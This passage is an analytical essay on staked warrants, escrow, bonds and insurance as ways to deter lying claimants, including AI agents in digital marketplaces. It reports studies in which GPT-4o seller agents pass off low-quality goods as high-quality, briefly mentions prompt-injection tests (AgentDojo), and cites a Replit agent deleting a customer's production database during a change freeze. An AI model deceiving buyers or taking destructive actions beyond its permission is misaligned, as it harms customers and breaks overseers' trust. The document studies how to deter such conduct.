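The result looks more modest when compared with the unpaid group in the third experiment. People who saw the staked label shared 27.4 points more of the true headlines than the unpaid group did, but also 15.7 points more of the false ones. The people who saw the label were still being paid for interesting headlines, and the warrants mainly offset the damage this payment did to the quality of what they shared.

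Nichols also tested how readers respond. In the second experiment, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines from 1 to 7. True headlines averaged 5.05 without a label, 5.21 with a free label that a previous participant had supposedly attached, and 5.41 with a staked label. But both labels also raised the average for false headlines, from about 2.1 to 2.4. In the third experiment, participants first used the staked label themselves. The label then raised their ratings of true headlines but not of false ones. In both experiments, the most partisan participants rated headlines about the same with and without a warrant.

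A liar could exploit the extra credibility a warrant gives by posting one, collecting money from everyone who trusts it, and accepting the loss once someone challenges it. Harper and Bambauer also note that people may believe a falsely warranted claim more until someone challenges it. A target who sees a warrant should therefore ask how long it has been open to challenge.

### A marketplace with human buyers

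Researchers in the same group then applied warrants to the sale of goods. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that staked claims limited deception in a marketplace with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers in this work as language models. However, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper that describes a marketplace of the same size in detail, lists seven scripted sellers, including one that always tells the truth and backs its claims, one that always cheats, and one that is honest until shortly before the end. The detailed results therefore show how people react to warrants, but provide little evidence of how language models behave when they can offer them.

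In the working paper's experiment, each person played a buyer for up to seven rounds and could buy up to three of seven products in each round. Half the buyers saw only the sellers' ratings, while the other half also saw which claims had a warrant and how each seller's earlier warrants had turned out. All sellers advertised high quality. A high-quality product cost 6 to make and was worth 14 to the buyer, while a low-quality one cost 2 and was worth 6. Either sold for 10, or for 12 with a warrant, for which the seller put 8 at risk.

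Buyers were willing to pay the premium. A warrant raised a product's sales by 0.31 units on average, and warranted products made their first sale 3.3 rounds earlier. Each additional point in the seller's net rating raised sales by 0.16 units, so a warrant added about as many sales as two rating points. The working paper concludes that warrants are worth nearly twice as much as reputation, but that compares a warrant with only one point. The result matters most for new sellers, who have no ratings yet.

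Buyers nevertheless did worse in the market with warrants. They had the same budget as other buyers but paid 20% more for warranted products, and total sales fell by 11.4%. Some also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the stake and lost the challenge fee. These challenges never hurt an honest seller because the judge was a program that knew each product's true quality, but some would have succeeded with a fallible judge.

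The stake was also too small to deter sellers who had no good products. Such a seller could falsely warrant a low-quality product, lose the challenge and still earn 12 − 2 − 8 = 2, so he would have profited even if every buyer had challenged him. A seller who could supply high-quality products had a reason to be honest if challenges were likely enough, because he could earn 6 by selling one with a warrant. The working paper's formula requires a stake larger than the profit from a lie, but that profit rises from 8 to 10 once the price includes the premium for a warrant.

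### TruthMarketTwin

Lei and colleagues replaced the human buyers and scripted sellers with language models in TruthMarketTwin, the previous section's example of a simulated market with an $8 stake. They ran each condition five times, with 10 sellers, 10 buyers and 10 rounds per run. All the agents used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and more capable models may behave differently.

Sellers chose what to make and what to advertise, and the platform fixed the prices. In the market with warrants, sellers could attach a stake to any claim, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge that claim after discovering the product's true quality. The table shows what each party gained per product.

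| What the seller does | Seller's margin | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high, with no challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high under a warrant and loses a challenge | −$2 | $3 |

As the previous section showed, the probability p that buyers challenge a false warrant must exceed 1/4 for lying to be less profitable than honestly selling high quality, and 5/8 for a seller who can make only low-quality products. A pure fraudster has nothing honest to sell, so he stops only when lying loses money. Since the lie earns $6 and a lost challenge costs $8, p must exceed 3/4.

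Lei and colleagues emphasize the threshold of 1/4, which suits an established market whose sellers can all make good products. Someone who makes an extravagant offer may have nothing to deliver, so the target of the offer should use 3/4 instead. If only one buyer in four challenged false claims, the stake would have to exceed $24 to deter a pure fraudster. Challenging a false warrant is profitable in TruthMarketTwin, so buyers who care only about money would challenge every one.

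After warrants were introduced, counterfeit sales, in which a seller passed off a low-quality product as high-quality, fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. Honest sales of high-quality products rose from 216 to 365, sellers' profits from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' utility from $776 to $1,485.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the number of counterfeits varied widely between runs. In another set of runs without warrants, Lei and colleagues also questioned the sellers about their plans. These sellers listed 131.6 counterfeits per run, almost three times as many as in the runs used for the comparison.

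The GPT-4o sellers also cheated far less than they could have. Each had $18 a round to spend on production, enough for nine low-quality products. Advertising all nine as high-quality would have earned $54, compared with $16 for four honest high-quality ones. If every seller had done this in every round, each run would have produced 900 counterfeits. The market without warrants therefore looked safer than it would have with a model that pursued profit more consistently, which could have exploited it much further.

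One result supports using stakes alongside reputation. Lei and colleagues asked sellers in the market without warrants to imagine that the current round was the last. All of them chose to sell low-quality products, since a bad rating could no longer hurt them. A seller can still lose a stake in the last round. In the market with warrants, sellers offered more genuine high-quality products as the rounds went on, with no drop at the end.

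### Stress tests

Lei and colleagues then pressured the sellers by posting a notice in a channel where sellers could exchange messages. One notice announced higher platform fees, another said competitors had cut prices by 18–25%, and another warned of a loan payment the seller couldn't afford. The table gives the averages per run.

| Condition | Counterfeits without warrants | Counterfeits with warrants | Buyers' utility without warrants | Buyers' utility with warrants |
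|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Warrants almost eliminated cheating when the notice concerned fees or a loan. In the price war, they barely improved honesty, and the small difference was well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens warrants because it squeezes profit margins and makes honesty less attractive.

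The payoffs don't support this explanation. The notice didn't change any price or cost in the simulation, so an honest sale still earned $4. A real price cut of $1 would have lowered the margin on an honest high-quality sale from $4 to $3 and on an unchallenged lie from $6 to $5. But the difference would still be $2, and a capable seller would still do better by being honest once p exceeded 1/4. The notice may have made GPT-4o's sellers reason differently, or the result may be chance. Five runs are too few to tell which.

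Sellers under pressure also cheated much less than sellers under no pressure, even without warrants. Stress is unlikely to be the reason. The sellers under pressure could exchange messages and the others apparently couldn't, so comparing the first row of the table with the rest mixes the effects of pressure and messaging. The comparisons within each row don't have this problem.

### When buyers buy everything

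Buyers in TruthMarketTwin had more money than they needed, so every listed product sold. A seller could therefore avoid the stake by advertising a low-quality product as high-quality without a warrant, and keep the full $6 with no risk of a challenge. Honest selling earned $4, so a seller interested only in profit would have ignored warrants and cheated as before.

The results suggest that the remaining cheats did something like this. With warrants, an average run had 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83.0 honest low-quality sales and 14.0 counterfeits. If no seller ever lost a stake, their total profit would be

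364.6 × 4 + 83.0 × 1 + 14.0 × 6 = 1,625.4

This exactly matches the profit that Lei and colleagues report, and the same calculation reproduces the buyers' utility. Unless the totals leave out forfeited stakes, the 14 counterfeits either carried no warrant or were not successfully challenged.

Cheating without a warrant paid so well that the payoffs alone can't explain why counterfeits fell. One possible reason is that sellers read in their instructions that buyers might not buy everything on offer and that a warrant would signal confidence. A seller who believed this would expect honest, warranted products to sell better, although in fact everything sold.

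More careful buyers would have made that belief true. A buyer who expects a claim of high quality without a warrant to be false expects to lose $4 by buying, so he refuses. Lei and colleagues show that sellers then do best by warranting their high-quality products, while a seller who falsely warrants a product faces a challenge and loses $2. This separation of honest from dishonest sellers depends on the target refusing extravagant offers that carry no stake, because a liar has no reason to post a stake if the target would accept the offer without one.

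### When buyers can't judge what they bought

TruthMarketTwin also reveals a product's true quality to the buyer immediately after the purchase, and its judge never makes mistakes. Someone who buys a chair can soon tell whether it wobbles, but a patient who recovers after taking an expensive supplement may never know whether the supplement helped.

Suppose buyers notice only 40% of counterfeits and challenge every one they notice. Since 40% is above 1/4, a seller who can make high-quality products is still better off being honest. But it is below 5/8 and 3/4, so sellers with only low-quality products and pure fraudsters would still lie under a warrant. Deterring a pure fraudster would require raising the stake from $8 to at least $15.

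Mistaken challenges raise the threshold for capable sellers too. As in the general formulas, the condition depends on the gap between q and e, which here must exceed 1/4. If q is 40%, the judge must take an honest seller's stake less than 15% of the time. TruthMarketTwin and the experiments by Nichols and by Mehta and colleagues do not address this problem, because in each the experimenters already knew the answer.

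Even with perfect judging, an honest seller needs money to post as a stake. Lei and colleagues note that warrants would help less if sellers had to fund their stakes from the same $18 that pays for production. One high-quality product and its stake would use up $12, leaving enough for three low-quality products. The seller would earn $7 in the round, less than the $9 he could make from nine low-quality products sold honestly without a stake. A buyer who wants high quality could avoid this by letting his own payment serve as the stake, so that the seller receives the $8 only after the buyer has checked the product.

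## Escrow and payment on delivery

Pascal could put his payment in escrow by leaving his wallet with the notary overnight and telling him to give it to the mugger once 20,000 livres have arrived. If the mugger is lying and the notary counts correctly, the mugger doesn't get the wallet. But he also loses nothing because he made no deposit, whereas with a bond he would have lost his gold ring.

An honest claimant doesn't need savings to accept escrow, but he must deliver before he receives any money. This isn't a hardship for an Operator who can create money. An inventor who needs an investor's money to build his machine can't use escrow unless the investor pays in stages and a bond covers each stage.

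If Pascal lost nothing by waiting, he could agree to escrow without asking how likely the promise is to be true. But if he has to cancel a trip worth 3 livres to be home at noon, the mugger can use the same argument on the trip that he used on the wallet, multiplying the reward until even a tiny chance of it seems worth 3 livres. To prevent this, Pascal needs a bond that repays him for the trip.

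### When escrow needs a bond as well

Let d be what waiting and preparation cost the target, while the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Under escrow, a liar receives w only if the judge misses the lie, which happens with probability 1 − q. If he has also posted a bond of B, he gains on average

(1 − q)w − (q + k)B

The bond deters him when

B ≥ (1 − q)w/(q + k)

The target breaks even on false claims when

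B ≥ ((1 − q)w + d)/q

The accurate judge from the earlier examples catches 80% of lies. With a payment of 10, a capital cost of 0.01 and no bond, a liar expects to gain 2 from each escrow and risks nothing, so he can try it on everyone he meets. A bond of about 2.5 deters him, compared with 12.3 when the target pays in advance. If Pascal also wants to recover the cost of his trip, he needs a bond of 6.25.

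Escrow alone works better on claimants who can deliver. Such a claimant does the work if (q − e)w is at least the cost c, and here (q − e)w is 7.8 and c is 2. Escrow alone is therefore enough when the target knows the claimant can do the job, or when the judge misses almost nothing and waiting does little harm.

Withholding the payment doesn't make up for a poor judge, because an honest claimant now risks losing the payment as well as the bond. With the judge who catches 5% of lies and wrongly punishes 4% of honest claimants, honest claimants drop out once the bond exceeds 152, but liars keep posting it until it reaches 158, so any bond large enough to deter liars also drives out honest claimants.

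Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, a proposed contract protocol for AI agents, gives a similar rule that also covers early payments. If P is the price and E is the part of it that the seller receives before anyone has judged the work, the bond must satisfy

B ≥ P(1 − q)/q + E

Sharma derives this for a seller whose costs nobody else knows by assuming those costs don't exceed the price. The same bond leaves a pure fraudster with no expected gain. A bond of 10% of the price, which Sharma calls the conventional figure, is large enough only if the judge catches at least 10 frauds in 11. Every dollar the seller receives early adds a dollar to the required bond.

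### Who goes first

Escrow is one way for two parties who distrust each other to trade when each would rather receive before giving. Computer scientists call an exchange fair if each party gets the other's item or neither gets anything, even if one of them cheats (*Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters*, 2010).

Pagnia and Gärtner published *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* in 1999. When two people trade digital items by sending messages, neither can obtain the other's item at the start, and both can at the end. Each message changes only what its recipient can do, so one person becomes able to obtain the other's item first and can then stop sending messages. Randomized protocols can make this advantage small, but they take many messages and usually assume that the two sides have similar computing power. A deterministic guarantee of fairness requires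 a third party whom both sides trust. In an example from Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, two anonymous people want to reveal their identities simultaneously, so a third party collects their digital identity cards and forwards them only when it has both.

In an optimistic protocol, the two sides deal directly and call on the third party only if something goes wrong. This is cheaper, but Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely protocol of this kind, a player who waits for the other side instead of calling the third party gives the other side an advantage. For a while, the other side alone can decide whether the contract takes effect. A seller in that position could show the buyer's signed offer to a rival buyer, get a better price, and cancel the original deal.

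A program can sometimes serve as the third party and settle at once. Two people who trade digital currencies on the same blockchain can put both transfers into one transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. A program can also check some kinds of work. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for paying AI agents, the developer of a small escrow system called Idios describes a mode in which the client records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the expected result. The program pays as soon as the worker's submission matches it. This only helps a client who can identify the exact result in advance, such as one who has lost a file but kept its hash. A program could confirm that Pascal had received 20,000 units of a digital currency, but it couldn't check whether he was happy.

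### Deposits from both sides

Some arrangements try to avoid needing a judge by making everyone lose if they disagree. A passenger might tear a banknote in two, give one half to a taxi driver, and promise the other half on arrival. Neither half is worth anything alone, so neither person gains by breaking the agreement. But out of spite, the driver could still strand her, or she could still refuse to hand over her half.

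In a double deposit, both sides lock up money that a program releases only if they agree. Suppose Pascal locks up his payment of 10 and a deposit of 10, and the mugger locks up a deposit of 10. If both confirm delivery, Pascal gets his deposit back and the mugger collects 20. If they never agree, all 30 stay locked.

Pascal's deposit gives him a reason to confirm a genuine delivery, because refusing would cost him another 10, but it gives him the same reason to confirm a false one. If the mugger brings nothing, Pascal loses 10 by confirming and 20 by refusing. He can propose that each man take back his own money, but the mugger can say no. The result depends on who is more willing to lose money, not on whether the claim is true. A double deposit therefore deters a liar only if he believes the target would refuse despite the extra loss.

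Adding a judge removes this problem. In Idios, the client locks up the payment and the worker locks up collateral. If the client files a dispute, arbitrators who have also posted bonds vote on it, and the winner takes both the payment and the collateral. If too few arbitrators vote in time, each side gets its money back, except for the client's filing fee. The developer wrote in the *ERC-8183* discussion that collateral had led to far fewer disputes, but later withdrew the claim because the deployment was too small to have a meaningful dispute rate. Requiring collateral may well deter workers who know they can't do a job, but Idios provides no evidence of how many.

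### ERC-8183

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a common escrow program for jobs on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. They first published the draft in February 2026. A client pays for the job, a provider does it, and an evaluator acts as judge. A job goes through these steps:

1. The client describes the job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. Once the client and a provider have agreed on a price, the client pays it into the program. From then on, the client can't withdraw the money unilaterally before the deadline.
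3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as its hash.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, and the program pays the provider, or rejects it, and the program refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

The evaluator can be a third party, a program that checks a mathematical proof, or the client. The evaluator's decision is final, so the provider can't appeal a mistake.

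The last step favors the client when the evaluator doesn't respond. A provider can submit good work and go unpaid, even though the client may already have the work. If the client is also the evaluator, it can get the work for free by not responding. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for commerce between agents, therefore finds that ERC-8183 gives an honest provider no assured route to acceptance.

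They also describe the opposite failure, in which an escrow program runs correctly but pays for bad work because an evaluator approved it on little evidence. Of the 12 systems and standards they examined, seven offered a limited guarantee against this and five offered none, although some of these only handle payments and don't judge work. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* quotes one developer as saying, "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work."

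Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) cites weak evidence for this complaint. One participant in the discussion counted only twelve requests to resolve a job among 96,475 registered agents, and Moonbeam concludes that people skip verification whenever it is optional. But many of those agents may never have done a job, so the count is a poor measure of how often clients check the work they pay for.

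The draft requires no bond from the provider. The worst that can happen to a bad agent is that it doesn't get paid, as the developer of AgentBond, a proposed extension, wrote in the *ERC-8183* discussion. Developers can add a bond through a hook, an extra program that runs before and after each step.

One hook that Crapis and colleagues describe shows why a bond can be necessary. A client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. As soon as the client funds the job, the hook sends the agent the currency to be exchanged, while the escrow program holds the agent's fee. If the agent disappears, the client recovers the fee but loses the currency. Rejecting the job doesn't help, because the hook then returns whatever the agent had deposited to the agent. If the currency is worth $1,000 and the fee is $5, the agent can steal the $1,000, and the escrow protects only the $5. Sharma's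 protocol would require a bond of at least $1,000 if it counted the currency as an early payment.

### VCAP and PACT

Two other proposals, VCAP and PACT, are internet-drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The task force sets many of the internet's technical standards. Both drafts are the work of individuals, and the task force has not adopted either. The current versions expire in March 2027.

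In *VCAP* (Stone, 2026), a marketplace holds the client's money and asks an independent verifier to check the work. The marketplace then pays the provider or refunds the client based on the verifier's signed result. In the March 2026 version, the case goes to a human reviewer if the verifier doesn't answer within a time limit, which is 30 minutes by default. This treats the provider more fairly than ERC-8183's automatic refund, but the marketplace has to employ reviewers.

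The automatic check can be very weak. In one form, it looks for an expected phrase on a web page, so a provider could pass by publishing the phrase without doing the work. The provider's delivery message also has an optional field for skipping the check. If a marketplace honored that field without asking the client, dishonest providers could avoid being checked. Stone published a newer version in September 2026.

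Sharma's PACT adds a bond from the seller and a separate fund to pay for checking. The service that holds the money must refuse any contract whose bond is too small under the formula above, and it may not judge the work. If the seller subcontracts part of the job, he still owes the buyer the full remedy when the subcontractor fails. Otherwise he could pass the job to a penniless agent he controls and offer only its tiny bond as compensation.

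Sharma's first version, from July 2026, paid sellers on delivery and then gave anyone a limited time to prove fraud. By default, the September version pays only after a verifier approves the work. Sharma explains that early payment gives sellers the use of their money a few hours or days sooner, but locking up a bond large enough to make early payment safe costs more than ten times what that benefit is worth.

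How well this works depends on the cost of checking. If checking costs a small fraction of a percent of the price, the verifier can check every delivery. At around 1%, checking a sample is more economical, but the necessary bond approaches the full price. Sharma finds that above roughly 10%, no bond a sensible seller would post makes it worthwhile for outsiders to look for fraud.

If a verifier checks every delivery, Sharma sets q to 1 and requires no bond for deterrence. This is too optimistic, since a verifier can check every delivery and still miss a fraud. In Sharma's example, a test that measures only the share of correct rows in a table will pass a seller who returns a single correct row instead of millions. PACT therefore also requires a completeness test for such jobs, but other tests will have other gaps.

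PACT may also fail to compensate the buyer for waiting. In Sharma's sample contract, the price is $180, the seller's bond is $18, and the bond reimburses the buyer only for money the seller has already received. A seller who never delivers has received nothing, so the rule for missed deadlines, read literally, returns the $180 to the buyer and the whole bond to the seller, however much the buyer lost by waiting. The contract offers an alternative setting based on the full price, which a buyer with a deadline of his own should choose.

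### Who gets the provider's bond

Developers who want to add bonds to ERC-8183 disagree about what should happen to a forfeited bond. According to Moonbeam, the designs under discussion burn it, so nobody receives the money. Moonbeam wants the bond to compensate the client, up to the damage the judge finds. It is building a service that would provide this kind of guarantee, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. AgentBond would also send the money to the client.

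In Sharma's July version, whoever proved the fraud received their costs and a small bounty from the bond, and the rest went to a neutral recipient, so a cheated buyer recovered nothing from it. The September version compensates the buyer before it pays any bounty. Anything left over still goes to a neutral recipient by default, to discourage false complaints. EigenLayer, a system in which operators of blockchain services put up collateral, made a similar change. Its *Protocol Council Evaluation* describes a move from always burning or locking forfeited funds to letting services use them to compensate people who were harmed.

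Escrow gives clients a reason to make false complaints, because a client who wins one gets a refund and may keep the work. Burning the bond can't remove that reason. Escrow also allows a smaller bond to compensate the client, since the refund covers the price and leaves only the remaining loss.

Moonbeam's limit is therefore reasonable, although the client loses a little on average when the judge misses some lies. If Pascal's notary catches the mugger, Pascal gets his wallet back and 3 livres for the trip. In the one case in five where the notary misses the lie, Pascal loses 13 livres, so each false claim costs him 2.6 livres on average. He could accept that loss or ask for a larger award, which would give the mugger more reason to fear a false complaint.

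### Damage that a refund doesn't repair

The client can lose far more than the price. An AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a period when nobody was supposed to change the code. Refunding the agent's fee would not have restored the data.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a separate bond for such cases. The paper divides an agent's actions into three classes. Reversible actions are those the operator can undo. Compensable actions cause a limited loss that both sides can measure, such as the cost of restoring deleted records. Excluded actions, such as leaking private data or making an irreversible transfer, can cause harm that nobody can reliably repair or measure in advance.

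Before the agent takes an action whose harm can be compensated, its operator commits to a contract that specifies what the agent may access or change, how to repair a mistake, which losses count and how to calculate the payout. The bond must cover the largest possible payout plus all the operator's other open commitments, so the operator can't pledge the same money to several customers. For example, if an agent deletes too many records from a database, the operator first restores a backup. The bond then pays for the remaining losses, based on the number of lost records and the length of the outage.

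If the company that hosts the database has signed the records supporting these figures, the program can calculate the payout, and it pays unless someone disputes the claim within a set time. If only the agent's operator has signed the records, they go to an arbitrator, since the operator has a reason to understate the damage.

In simulated database failures, the bond reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 percentage points, give or take 12.6, compared with a system that only controlled permissions and repaired what it could. Adding a fund that pays for damage would be expected to have this effect, and the result doesn't show whether operators would become more careful. An ordinary company that held the bond and applied the same rules paid out the same amounts. The blockchain version helps only if the customer fears that this company would refuse to pay or suppress a complaint.

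Bindschaedler and colleagues don't extend the bond to excluded actions, even if the contract sets a maximum payout, because limiting the payout doesn't limit the harm. They would require explicit approval before an agent takes such an action.

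## Insurers and other guarantors

An honest inventor with no savings can't post a bond, and if he needs money before he can build his machine, he can't accept escrow either. A guarantor can help by agreeing to pay the investor out of its own money if the inventor's claim proves false. The investor then has to judge whether the guarantor can and will pay, which is usually easier than judging a new invention.

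A guarantor also has a reason to investigate, because it loses money if it backs bad machines. An investor who puts 10 into one machine won't spend 5 on an engineer's report, but a guarantor that backs hundreds of machines can employ an engineer. Its willingness to back a claim is therefore some evidence that the claim is true.

### Who bears the loss

In a warranty, the seller promises to pay the buyer if the product fails. In a surety bond, a guarantor pays the target and then recovers the money from the claimant, who agreed in advance to repay it. In insurance, the claimant pays a premium and the insurer bears the loss.

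Suppose Pascal pays 10, the stake is 12.5, and the judge catches 80% of lies and wrongly punishes 2% of honest claimants. A surety charges a fee of 0.3. An insurer believes that one applicant in ten is lying but can't tell which, so it expects to pay out, per policy,

(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) × 12.5 ≈ 1.2

and charges that as its premium. The table leaves out the cost of capital.

| Arrangement | Liar pays in advance | Liar loses if caught | Liar's average gain |
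|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty backed by a deposit | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Surety bond | 0.3 | 12.5 | −0.3 |
| Insurance | 1.2 | 0 | 8.8 |

Pascal receives 12.5 under all three arrangements when the judge catches a lie. But only the warranty and the surety bond make the claimant bear the full loss, so only they deter him from lying. Insurance that is this profitable for liars will attract more of them, and the premium will rise. If honest claimants spend 2 on delivery, they drop out once the premium passes 8, when about four in five customers are liars. An insurer that could recognize a liar would charge him at least 10, which is all he hopes to gain. Insurance therefore deters liars only as far as the insurer can tell them from honest claimants.

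A surety bond leaves the claimant with something at stake only if he can repay the surety. The surety can accept security that Pascal couldn't easily use, such as a mortgage on the inventor's workshop or a share of his future earnings. A penniless mugger can offer neither, so a surety that backed him would bear the loss itself, as an insurer does. Bindschaedler and colleagues let a surety post the bond for an AI agent's operator. The operator's level of care then depends partly on what it has agreed to repay the surety.

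### What buyers can learn from a warranty

The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that warranties can reveal a product's quality. Suppose a machine is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it breaks down. Good machines break down 5% of the time and poor ones 50%, and buyers can't tell them apart. If half the machines are good, a buyer will pay up to 72.5 for one without a warranty.

The seller of a good machine can earn more by promising to pay the buyer 100 if it breaks down. The buyer then gets 100 either way and will pay up to 100, while the warranty costs the seller only 5 on average. Once sellers of good machines offer warranties, buyers infer that a machine without one is poor and pay at most 50 for it. The seller of a poor machine can't gain by copying the warranty, because he could charge 100 but would pay out 50 on average, which leaves him with the same 50.

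The warranty works only if both sides can observe a breakdown. If buyers could prove one breakdown in ten, the warranty would cost the seller of a poor machine only 5, and he would gladly offer it. As with any stake, a larger payout can make up for a low detection rate, but no payout helps if nobody can prove that the product failed.

### Verifiable Agent Insurance

How often a program can establish that an AI agent has failed is a question that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, tested at Carnegie Mellon University. Their system works as follows:

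1. The company that provides an agent registers a promise on a blockchain, for example that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It sets a payout, such as 0.1 ether, and deposits a reserve, such as 1 ether. It can't change the rule without registering a new promise.
2. While the agent works, software logs each tool it uses and each permission the user gives. The provider keeps the log. After every entry, the user receives a signed digital fingerprint of the log, so the provider can't alter it unnoticed.
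3. A user who finds a violation files a challenge and posts a bond. The escrow program sets the payout aside.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule. If the log is missing or altered, the provider loses.
5. If the verifier finds a violation, the user gets the payout and the bond back. Otherwise the payout returns to the reserve and the provider receives the user's bond.

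Despite its name, this is a bond that the provider funds itself. No insurer takes on the risk and nobody pays a premium. This helps deterrence because the provider loses its own money. But it doesn't help an honest provider without money, and users can't collect more than the reserve holds unless someone adds to it.

The researchers applied the system to three sets of test tasks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions where an agent will read them, τ³-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and ClawsBench simulates office work. For the last two, they also modified the agent software to produce more structured records. For example, an agent could ask for permission through a tool that logs the answer, instead of asking in conversation.

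| Tasks | Runs with violations | Detected with original records | Detected with structured records | False positives, original | False positives, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | not tested | 8.2% | not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of tasks. AgentDojo supplied most of the violations, and the total for structured records reuses AgentDojo's original results. For customer service, the original records revealed fewer than one violation in five.

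These percentages would equal the detection rate q and the wrongful forfeiture rate e only if users challenged every run. Protecting a payment of 10 would then require a stake of 10/0.636 ≈ 15.7 with the original records and 12.5 with structured ones. If users noticed and challenged only half of the violations, q would halve and both stakes would double. For customer service with the original records, the stake would have to be 56 even if users challenged every run.

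False positives matter less if users rarely challenge honest agents. A user who challenges a clean run without knowing how the verifier will rule has a 6.7% chance of winning the payout, so a bond above about 7% of the payout makes such challenges unprofitable. But some users can predict the ruling. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gives her address in the message, and the system flags the email because her address isn't on the structured list. A user who knew this could create the same situation on purpose and collect the payout.

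The reserve can also run out before a cheated user files a claim. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that a provider who knows how to make its agent break a promise could do so in its own sessions and collect the reserve itself. Anyone can see afterwards that the reserve is empty, which would hurt the provider's reputation but won't deter a provider that plans to disappear.

The system can assess only what the logs record. It could enforce a limit on payments, which would have covered the case of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. But it can't determine whether an article that an agent published is defamatory.

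### Inferring the risk from a premium

An outside insurer's premium gives the target some information that a provider's own deposit doesn't. An insurer that wants to avoid losing money must charge at least the amount it could lose multiplied by the chance of losing it. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment system in which an underwriter, who prices and takes on risk, quotes terms for each job. In the paper's example, a user gives an agent $10 to exchange for Canadian dollars. The underwriter asks the agent for $1 in collateral and the user for a $0.20 premium. The underwriter could lose the other $9, so it must think the chance of failure is no more than 0.20/9, or about 2.2%.

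This is the chance that the insurer will have to pay, which differs from the chance that the claim is false. If r is the chance of a payout and f the chance that the claim is false, then r = fq + (1 − f)e, so

f = (r − e)/(q − e)

If an insurer covers Pascal for 12.5 and charges 1.6 with no margin for profit, r is 12.8%, and with the accurate judge f is about 14%. The poor judge catches 5% of lies and wrongly punishes 4% of honest claimants, so with that judge r is always between 4% and 5%. An insurer sure that the claim was true would charge almost as much as one sure that it was false, so Pascal could learn very little from the price.

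The target also needs to know how much collateral the claimant has posted. In the formula that Hua, Peng and colleagues use, the collateral rises steeply with the estimated risk, and the premium covers only what remains. If M is the amount at risk and p is the estimated chance of failure, then

D = M/(1 + exp(−s(p − m)))

premium = p(M − D)(1 + λ)

Here D is the collateral, m is the risk at which the underwriter asks for half of M, s sets how steeply the collateral rises with risk, and λ is the margin for costs and profit. With M = $100, m = 0.15, s = 20 and no margin, an agent with a 5% chance of failure posts about $12 and the premium is $4.40. An agent with a 40% chance of failure posts more than $99 and the premium is $0.27, so anyone who compared only the premiums would choose the riskier agent.

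A claimant can also mislead the target by collecting several quotes and showing only the lowest, which comes from the most optimistic insurer. The target can avoid this by asking insurers for quotes himself.

The researchers also simulated 5,000 transactions with agents that failed 15% of the time on average. When the premium equaled the expected loss, users insured 44.6% of transactions, and average losses fell by 61%. At twice that premium, they insured 12.6%, and losses fell by 24%. The underwriter that charged only the expected loss finished $1,412 in debt. Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that this premium can't cover unusually large losses. By their formulas, it breaks even on average, so the debt probably reflects bad luck. Still, an underwriter with no margin or reserve can't survive bad luck, and the 61% reduction depends on the underwriter continuing to pay claims after its money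 runs out.

Underestimating risk had a much larger effect. An underwriter that overlooked all the risk attracted users to 82% of transactions and lost $67,483. A low premium may therefore come from a careless insurer that won't be able to pay.

### Insurers that post an agent's stake

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that insurers post stakes on behalf of AI agents. The agent pays a premium and lets the insurer inspect logs it wouldn't want to publish. A customer who suffers a loss files a claim and posts a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the customer can escalate the dispute. Both sides then post further bonds, and an independent verifier decides. Several insurers can cover the same agent, with one testing whether attackers can manipulate it and another checking the limits on its spending.

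Hu and Chen prove that the agent, the customer and the insurer can all do best by behaving honestly if three conditions hold. Customers must find it worthwhile to escalate valid claims, and the insurer's stake must cover the customer's loss. The remaining condition deters the agent:

S + V > G

The agent will be honest only if S + V > G, where G is what it gains by misbehaving, S is the deductible it has deposited with the insurer, and V is the value of its future business. The insurer's stake isn't included because the agent doesn't lose it. If the agent could steal 100 and has deposited 20, its future business must be worth more than 80. A fraudster who plans to disappear has no future business to lose, so he would have to deposit more than 100, and he might as well post an ordinary bond.

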